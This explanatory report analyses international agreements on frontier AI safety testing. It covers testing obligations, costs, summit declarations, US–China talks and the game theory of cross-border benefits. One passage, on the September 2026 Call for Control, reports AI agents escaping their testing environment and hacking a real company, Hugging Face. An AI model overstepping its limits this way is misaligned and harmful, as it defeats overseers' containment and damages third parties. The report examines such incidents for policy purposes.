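# International agreements on frontier AI safety testing: domestic subsidies, side payments and benefits that cross borders

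## What a testing agreement asks of each country

In an international agreement on frontier AI safety testing, governments promise one another that the most capable AI models will go through specified tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The agreement may be a treaty or a looser set of standards that each government applies at home. Negotiating one is difficult because a few countries would bear most of the cost of making many countries safer.

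In 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, judged that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 marked a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks on its own. Banks and hospitals everywhere run software that such models can attack. In October 2026 AI helped to find two critical flaws in technology used almost everywhere, and *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that states and firms in many countries had to repair their systems in a hurry. Yet only the US government has direct authority over Anthropic. If it makes the company test every new model, American firms and taxpayers pay for the tests, while banks in other countries, such as Brazil, also become safer without paying.

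In economics, a spillover is the part of a policy's benefit or harm that falls on other countries. A country free rides when it benefits from other countries' testing without sharing the cost.

A frontier developer is a company or laboratory that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety test, or evaluation, is a structured attempt to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies and whether its safeguards hold. A testing obligation is a duty that a country accepts to make its developers' models undergo specified safety tests. The duty rests on the state even when a company does the testing. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models or develops tests for them, whatever its official name. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American body has changed its name twice, and NIST, the standards agency that houses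 it, now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Most published figures still appear under the previous name, CAISI.

Governments also have to agree on which models to cover. Most of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) set the threshold by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it tends to rise with capability and outsiders can measure it. The proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A low threshold covers developers in many countries, giving each of those countries something to lose by signing, while a high one affects only a handful.

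### Four obligations of rising strictness

The least demanding obligation is to share test methods: the tasks, the scoring rules, and what each institute has learned about measuring well. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, for example, reports that the institute is sharing its findings on how much computing a test needs with international partners. This kind of sharing takes little besides staff time, since no company has to give anyone access to a model.

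A duty to test and report goes further, requiring each country to make its developers run agreed tests and to pass the results to the other members. Developers can do the testing themselves, which protects their secrets, although Scholefield and colleagues note the conflict of interest in asking a company to look for faults in its own product. Reports are most useful when readers can compare them, and according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, the signatories of a French-led declaration of November 2026 promised to work towards a standard format. A developer can lose customers because of a bad report. Host governments may dislike disclosure too. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

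Giving outside evaluators access to a model before its release is an even heavier duty, and how heavy depends on how deep the access goes. With black-box access, evaluators type prompts and read the answers, as any customer would. White-box access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers set during training, which are in effect the product), its internal activations, and the right to retrain it. Scholefield and colleagues review work by some researchers who would leave routine black-box tests to private auditors and reserve the most sensitive tests for public bodies whose staff hold security clearances.

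American developers already grant much of this access voluntarily. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and a stolen copy of such a version would be worth more to an attacker than any model on sale. Because of this risk, an institute may obtain the deepest access only to models from its own country, in which case the members of an agreement would have to accept one another's results. Some testing across borders already happens, however. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable (another Anthropic model) list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found.

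The strictest obligation is to withhold release if a model fails a test. In many treaty proposals, the results determine whether a company may continue developing or deploying the model at all. In an agreement, "fail" means that the test found a danger or that the safeguards did not work. Engineers may use the word in the opposite sense, saying that a model fails a dangerous-capability test when it cannot do the dangerous task.

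Test results also don't always show whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that cannot do the task is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. They also quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A country that accepts this duty therefore accepts that it will sometimes hold back a harmless product and sometimes let a harmful one through.

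### What testing costs, and who pays

The relevant figure for a country is its incremental cost, the extra cost it bears because it complies. This is less than the full cost of testing, because the large developers already run some dangerous-capability tests voluntarily.

Institute budgets are the best public evidence of the staff and computing that testing requires. By IFP's count, CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year $10 million loan. IFP estimated that a minimal version would cost $26 million a year, and one able to do everything the government has assigned to it would cost $84 million. Most of that would go to staff. Each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, while IFP budgets computing at only 8 percent of the total for staff and overheads. The Federation of American Scientists memo *A National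 Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a more expensive design with high-security computing facilities, which would cost $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set up. Funding alone is not enough, because the people who can do this work earn far more in industry. The president's science adviser conceded this to Congress, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

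Britain spends more than the United States. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an extra £120 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. All these budgets pay for research and standards as well as tests, so they overstate the cost of testing alone.

Testing a model looks cheap compared with training it. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, put the cost of a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations at around $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the $191 million she gave for training Google's Gemini. Both figures are estimates, and Wilson called the calculation back-of-the-napkin. They are also two years old, and tests have grown since.

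AISI found that models could solve about 8 percent of the tasks in its cyber suite only when allowed to use 10 million or more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model AISI tried could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute warns that the most informative evaluations "may be expensive", and says elsewhere that it and other evaluators can afford fewer runs as each run costs more.

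It is less clear how expensive testing is. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a third-party summary and so a weak source, reports that AISI's cyber runs cost about $10 on average and $60 at most, with a budget of 50 million tokens. At the upper price, a run of a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and a thousand such runs would cost $1.2 million. That is a lot for an institute with $15 million a year but very little for a frontier developer. CNA reports that Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion last year. That figure covers all the company's spending, not just training, but IFP's fully equipped testing centre, which would serve the entire industry, would cost about 0.7 percent of it.

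Developers probably fear delay and lost sales most, and none of these budgets includes them. A company that must wait for test results gives untested rivals time to catch up. In its comparison of models on cyber tasks, AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A three-month hold would use up between two fifths and three quarters of a 4 to 7 month lead. The comparison covers capability in one field and does not measure market share, and many customers would not switch to a rival over a few months' delay. Still, a hold of the same length would hurt a developer more as its lead shrinks.

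The developer bears the delay, the lost sales and the risk to its secrets. Its home country shares the loss through wages, taxes and any strategic advantage it saw in being ahead. Foreign customers who wanted the model also have to wait.

Taxpayers fund the institutes, and sometimes they are not taxpayers in the developer's country. When AISI tests an American model, the British public pays for part of that model's safety. Developers could pay outside assessors directly, but an assessor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each large company put 0.05 percent of its AI capital spending, about $10–50 million at the time, into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors.

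### The participation condition

A country has reason to join an agreement, and to stay in it, only if it is at least as well off inside as outside, given what the other countries do. This is the participation condition. With W for a country's welfare, meaning all its benefits less all its costs, it reads:

W(in) ≥ W(out)

W(out), on the right-hand side, is what the country would have if it stayed out while the others went ahead, not what it had before negotiations began. It therefore includes the safety that the country would get for free from the others' tests, so an agreement that works well can make staying out more attractive.

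Members can make staying outside the agreement less attractive. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises one such plan, by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in which countries without their own frontier developers would open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release tests and independent audits.

Among rivals, W(in) also depends on what the other countries do. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational for either power only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A developer loses ground if it waits while its competitor sells, but neither loses ground if both wait. Economists call a coalition stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

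Money can change the comparison, but discussions of "incentives" often run together three flows that affect it quite differently.

A domestic subsidy here means money or services that a government gives developers in its own country to cover or offset the cost of testing. It shifts the cost from companies to taxpayers in the same country, so it does not by itself raise W(in) for the country as a whole. It can, however, reduce opposition from the firms that would otherwise pay.

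A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that one country gives another in return for joining or complying with the agreement. It raises the recipient's W(in), does not change its W(out), and costs the giver something. The payment is conditional if the giver releases, continues or withdraws it depending on whether the recipient complies.

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI systems, computing power, skills or revenue. If a country receives these whether or not it signs, W(in) and W(out) rise by the same amount and it has no more reason to join than before. Sharing may still be justified on other grounds, such as fairness, but it is a side payment only if the country gives something in return. For example, CNA reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million of model credits to a British biosecurity programme. If a government made that offer,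 it would count as a side payment only if Britain took on some duty in exchange. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal to use benefit sharing to draw states into a framework convention on AI, which could work only if non-members did not receive the benefits.

### Why a few governments decide

The condition has to hold for every member, but some members matter far more than others. Few countries can assemble the chips, specialist staff and, above all, capital needed to build a frontier model. The leading companies' capital spending already ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion when Koivula and Tlaie wrote in July 2025. American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one, according to Stanford's AI Index, cited in the Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Britain has the world's best-funded testing institute but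 trails the United States and China in building models.

If the United States and China stayed out of a testing agreement, a hundred other countries could sign it and it would still not directly cover most of the models that worry them. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but only a government with power over a developer, or over a market the developer depends on, can make it comply. The French-led declaration of November states that frontier models "transcend national borders", but neither the United States nor China signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

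Even if both governments wanted to join, they would need to strengthen their oversight of AI developers. Delo notes that no federal law in the United States requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to the government. The Chinese state has wide powers over its technology companies and has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. But it spreads oversight across several agencies, some of which lack the technical capacity to test those models.

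## What countries have agreed on testing so far

As of late November 2026, no international agreement requires countries to make their developers' models pass a shared safety test. Governments have signed declarations and linked their testing institutes in a network, and the United States and China have opened talks. The European Union imposes binding evaluation duties, but through its own law, which applies to any developer that sells there. None of these arrangements pays a country to take part, and only the EU law carries fines.

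### The summits of 2023 to 2025

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there together with the EU. They agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, but accepted no duty to test them. Several leading developers agreed separately to let governments test new models before release, and Britain founded the institute now called AISI to do the testing.

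At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. This resembles the strictest obligation in a testing agreement, withholding a model that fails, except that each company chose its own limit and judged its own compliance, and no government promised to enforce the commitments.

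The Paris summit of February 2025 involved more countries but required less of them. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI. Britain and the United States refused, for different reasons. According to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*, the British government thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

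### Joint tests by the institutes

While leaders negotiated declarations, the testing institutes began to work together. Ten members first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

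The network's main activity is joint testing, in which several institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the scores. This matters for any agreement that requires countries to accept one another's results, because a model should not pass in London and fail in Singapore just because the two teams worded their prompts differently.

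Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 to test whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Participants from nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in five categories, such as violent crime and breaches of privacy. A second AI model graded the answers, and human annotators checked its grades. How well the safeguards worked varied by language, and so did the reliability of the automated grader. An institute that relied on an automated grader could therefore misjudge a model in languages that its staff couldn't check.

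A further exercise in July 2025 tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Because tests of agents were so new, the participants focused more on how to run them than on the scores.

All of this involves only sharing methods, the lightest kind of obligation. The institutes chose models that were already available, so no developer had to give access to an unreleased one, and no member can penalise another for not taking part. Each institute pays its own costs. When the network first met, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but not as a reward for accepting tests.

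### The EU's binding duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That is the highest threshold in the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed. A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025. For models already on the market at that point, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

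The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and they may ask for access to the source code and the running model. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. Even if testing costs many times Wilson's estimate of $235,000, complying would be far cheaper than paying such a fine.

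A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties under the Act. Signatories promise to test their own models and, with some exceptions, to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by some other means that they do.

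The Act does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a model, and it largely exempts research done before a model goes on the market. It also does not bind governments outside the EU. Its leverage over developers comes from the size of the European market, which they must give up if they refuse the duties. But if a company kept its newest model out of Europe, Europeans would lose the product and still be exposed to attacks by people using it elsewhere.

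### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement during the UN General Assembly. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems escaped their tests and broke into real computer systems. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI's agents left their testing environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

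The leaders asked companies to carry out mandatory testing of models before deployment and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also asked UN member states to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds.

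The Straits Times lists 20 countries and the EU as signatories: Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Hindustan Times (2026) counts 22 political leaders, which fits the same list because both Finland's president and its prime minister signed. Stanciuc names the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important absentees.

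Signing committed these governments to very little. The statement is not binding, does not specify the thresholds and does not create a testing regime, as Hindustan Times points out. Most of the developers that would have to run the mandatory tests are in countries that did not sign. The participation condition was therefore easy to meet for the signatories, because they asked for tests that would make them safer and that others would mostly pay for. The Call is good evidence of demand for testing, but it doesn't show how much any signatory would give up to get it.

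### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to gather company commitments to a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Companies had already made safety promises in Seoul, but in a text of their own.

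It is not entirely clear which governments signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, with a note that the list is being updated. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. According to ABC Color, these nine are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended, so the Dutch list may include late endorsements or simply everyone who took part. The evening after the Dutch list appeared, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) still counted six countries.

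The wording also differs: the French and Dutch copies list verification among the matters on which the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy omits it. The word probably belongs in the text, since the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's own version.

Of the six governments on the shorter list, all but France had already signed the Call for Control. The addition of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft is more significant, because it means the Paris Call covers some of the most capable American models even though the US government did not sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions without signing. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

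The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They acknowledged the particular danger that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

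Some of these promises are weaker than they look. Developers will support tests by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without giving evaluators any more access to its models than before. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this requires nothing yet in countries whose authorities have no such standards.

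The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. BetaKit also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The text says that "clear incentives" can encourage developers to put safety first, without saying who would provide them or what they might be. It offers countries no money. In one provision, policymakers recognised a need for legal frameworks that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. If governments acted on that provision, a developer's home country could no longer disregard losses abroad.

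### Britain's early access to American models

AISI tests American models because American companies allow it to. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph article of 11 October relayed by Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, so the Telegraph is the only source for both the request and the reversal.

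That account gives no reason for the request, but an earlier American policy suggests one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that a White House executive order of June 2026 provides for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other "trusted partner". The preview is voluntary, and a classified threshold determines which models it covers. RUSI sees this as part of a wider shift in which access to frontier models becomes a question of national security and moves out of open politics. The US government may have wanted to see the models first or worried about copies of unreleased models leaving the country. Both motives are compatible with letting Britain test later.

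The request would also have hurt the United States by delaying AISI's search for vulnerabilities in American models until after release, when attackers could be looking for them too. The reported reversal therefore restored an arrangement that benefits both countries, but the United States could change its position again. Britain has no legal right to the models, and no treaty specifies what the United States would owe if it blocked access.

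### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in California in 2023. A follow-up in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. Four people who were there told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, the American limits on what technology China may buy. Even so, the two sides agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

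Anthropic's Mythos changed that in the spring of 2026 by alarming officials in Washington and Beijing. During the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Reuters).

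More talks followed in September, just before President Xi Jinping visited Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive and described them as part of consultations on trade and the economy. Because each country wants something from the other in those areas, discussing AI alongside them makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips, though neither government has announced such a deal.

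After the September summit, the White House announced in a fact sheet that the United States and China would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, meet again by November, and create a channel for telling each other about incidents. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

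Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before such a channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thought an agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The United States has started on domestic reporting. The administration's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

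In remarks prepared for the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the two governments have come in public to cooperating on frontier testing. However, Bessent was describing an expectation, and an exchange of practices would not require either country to test any models or show the other its results.

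Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Trump announced that they had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or when the two sides would negotiate them. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither report mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing practices, so it is still uncertain whether officials held the promised round.

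The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, but the rivalry between their countries continued. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

### What governments say they want

The United States wants to stay ahead of China and has mostly opposed binding rules. Bessent said in May that keeping this lead was of the utmost importance and that the government did not want to stifle innovation. After the Shenzhen meeting he called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers were already using. On this view, a test that delays American developers but not Chinese ones makes everyone less safe. But the administration's position shifted during the autumn. In September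 Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, in October his task force demanded incident reports, and in November he told reporters that the technology "may be too super".

China signed neither of the autumn declarations, though it says it supports international cooperation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired this year's APEC Senior Officials' Meeting, said its members had reached an important consensus on AI.

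American officials offer competing explanations for China's caution. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Washington proposes limits on a capability. He also thought they found the more extreme risks abstract, because Chinese policy favoured applying AI in industry over building the most general models. If so, China could argue that American companies are creating the danger and should pay to contain it. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubted that China was holding back by choice, since Chinese laboratories complain of a shortage of computing power. According to the newspaper, Beijing has often used its position behind the United States to win concessions in other negotiations. These are mostly American readings of Chinese motives, but they suggest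 that China might ask for something in return for joining and that American negotiators would resist giving it.

The EU prefers binding law and is the only major power to have applied it to frontier testing across its whole market. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also signed the Call for Control, but member states are divided. Germany and Spain signed it in September, while France did not. France then convened its own meeting, and Germany and Spain do not appear to have signed that meeting's declaration.

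Smaller and middle-sized countries generally want mandatory tests and a part in running them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. The signatories of the Call for Control also insisted that stronger oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Several of them would otherwise depend on foreign evaluators to judge whether a foreign model was safe.

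Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to negotiate a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. This may explain why he did not sign the September statement, although he has not said so. *International security of the AI* (2026), an article on the Lebanese site Libnanews, reports that Burnham offered AISI's expertise at the Paris meeting, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, favoured technical exchanges and stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Japan and France had already agreed in April to deepen cooperation on AI safety through the Hiroshima process, a G7 initiative, and Macron had supported Takaichi's wish to host an AI summit, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

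Governments will need the cooperation of AI companies, which have their own positions on testing. In September, OpenAI asked the United States to lead work on global technical standards, including common ways to classify incidents and judge safeguards. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not want these standards to automatically become licences or a requirement for approval before release. OpenAI and Anthropic were also reportedly negotiating a legally binding contract to test each other's models. The contract would cover only models already on sale, so the tests could find faults that a company had missed but could not stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

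### The arrangements compared

The table lists the arrangements roughly from most to least demanding. The Seoul commitments rank high because the companies promised a lot, though no one can enforce those promises.

| Arrangement | Main duty | Who takes part | Who is missing | Money and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers evaluate models and report incidents; the Commission can test models and restrict sales | The EU's 27 members; any developer selling the most capable models there | Governments outside the EU have no duties | Developers pay for their own tests; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
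| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Withhold a model above the company's own risk limit | 16 companies at the start | Governments, as parties with duties | No payments or fines |
| Voluntary access for national institutes | Developers let institutes test models, some before release | The American and British institutes and leading American developers | China | Taxpayers fund the institutes; no fine for refusing access |
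| Paris Call, 2026 | Disclose risks, support some outside tests, publish non-sensitive results | Six governments, or nine on the Dutch list; nine or ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | No payments or fines; unspecified "incentives" |
| Network of institutes | Share methods and run joint tests | Nine countries and the EU at the start | China | Members pay their own costs |
| US–China dialogue | Report incidents to each other; possibly exchange testing practices | United States and China | Everyone else | No announced payments or penalties |
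| Call for Control, 2026 | None that binds; signatories ask for mandatory tests | 20 countries and the EU | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | No payments or fines |

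## How benefits that cross borders change the bargain

A small example with invented numbers shows why governments ask others for mandatory tests more readily than they impose them at home.

Suppose country A hosts a frontier developer. Testing the developer's models costs A 100, counting staff, computing, delay and lost sales. The tests prevent accidents and attacks that would have cost 130 worldwide, 60 in A and 70 in country B. If A tests, the world is 30 better off (130 − 100), but A is 40 worse off (60 − 100), so it does not test alone. B wants A to test and can say so without paying anything.

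The outcome depends on how much of the benefit goes abroad. If that share is s, A keeps 130(1 − s), and it tests alone only if

130(1 − s) ≥ 100

This holds when s is at most 30/130, or about 23 percent, but in the example s is 54 percent. The share depends on the danger. Most of the benefit of catching a model that can attack software used worldwide goes abroad, while almost none does if the model threatens only A's own military networks. A government acting alone will therefore tend to test for dangers to itself and neglect the rest.

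A subsidy from A's government to the developer would leave A's loss at 40. B could persuade A to join by paying it, since B gains 70 and A needs only 40 to break even. But A can sometimes be brought in without any money.

### When the rival must test too

Suppose B hosts a rival developer. Of A's cost of 100, 30 is the tests themselves and 70 is sales that A's developer loses to the untested rival while waiting for results. If an agreement makes the rival wait as well, customers have no untested model to switch to, and A's cost falls to 30. Its benefit at home is still 60, so it gains 30 by joining. A would now test even if 77 percent of the benefit went abroad, because its benefit at home, 130(1 − s), has to cover only 30.

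The sales that A's developer lost went to B's developer, so they were not a loss to the world as a whole. The loss mattered because it fell on A, the country that had to decide.

B's tests also make A safer. If B's models are as dangerous as A's and cost as much to test, each country's tests bring benefits of 60 at home and 70 abroad. The table lists A's result first, then B's.

| | B tests | B does not test |
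|---|---|---|
| A tests | 100, 100 | −40, 140 |
| A does not test | 140, −40 | 0, 0 |

If both countries test, each gains 60 from its own tests and 70 from the other's, minus the testing cost of 30, for a net gain of 100. If only country A tests, country B gains 70 in safety and another 70 in sales, for a total of 140.

Both countries are better off if both test than if neither does, so both have a reason to sign. Yet each does 40 better by skipping its own tests, whatever the other does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, uses the same game to explain why treaties are fragile. A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but a state that breaks a treaty can decline to appear before the International Court of Justice, and nobody can force it to accept a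 punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must find it worthwhile to keep to the terms without an outside authority.

A reciprocal obligation can do this if B tests only as long as A does. If A cheats, it gains 40 in one round of model releases, getting 140 instead of 100, but loses 100 in every later round because B has stopped testing too. The FAO report describes the same mechanism in tuna fishing, where countries that have agreed to limit their catch can respond to cheating by catching more themselves.

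A threat to stop testing if the other side stops has to be believable. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* analyses deals in which each country promises to cut its emissions in proportion to the other's cuts. These promises improve the outcome when countries treat them as binding, but amount to "cheap talk" if both remain free to withdraw them. A promise to test for as long as the other side tests has the same weakness. Each government also needs a way to check whether the other is testing.

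Retaliation works best between two countries. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), points out that many theories of cooperation assume that countries never renegotiate after a breach. In practice they do, because punishing a breach usually hurts the countries that impose the punishment, which tempts them to settle for something milder. With three or more countries, renegotiation may make it impossible to design a treaty that sustains full cooperation. This is a reason to expect more from a narrow deal between the United States and China than from a testing treaty that depends on a hundred governments punishing one another.

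### When a reciprocal obligation is not enough

A country in the lead may refuse even an agreement that binds both countries equally if it expects to win without one. In the table, A gains 100 when both countries test. Suppose the shared delay also lets B's developer catch up, and A's government values the lost lead at 150. Signing would then leave A 50 worse off.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analyse this kind of choice in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk, without knowing the other's choice. Both are more likely to hurry when the advantage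 of being first exceeds the perceived risks of hurrying. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still hurry, but cooperation becomes more stable.

The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, which may overstate how far the race is winner-take-all. If the loser can build a similar system a few months later, being first is worth less and the leader loses less from an equal delay. But a government that believes the race is winner-take-all will act on that belief, and Bessent's remarks about the importance of staying ahead suggest that at least part of the US administration believes it.

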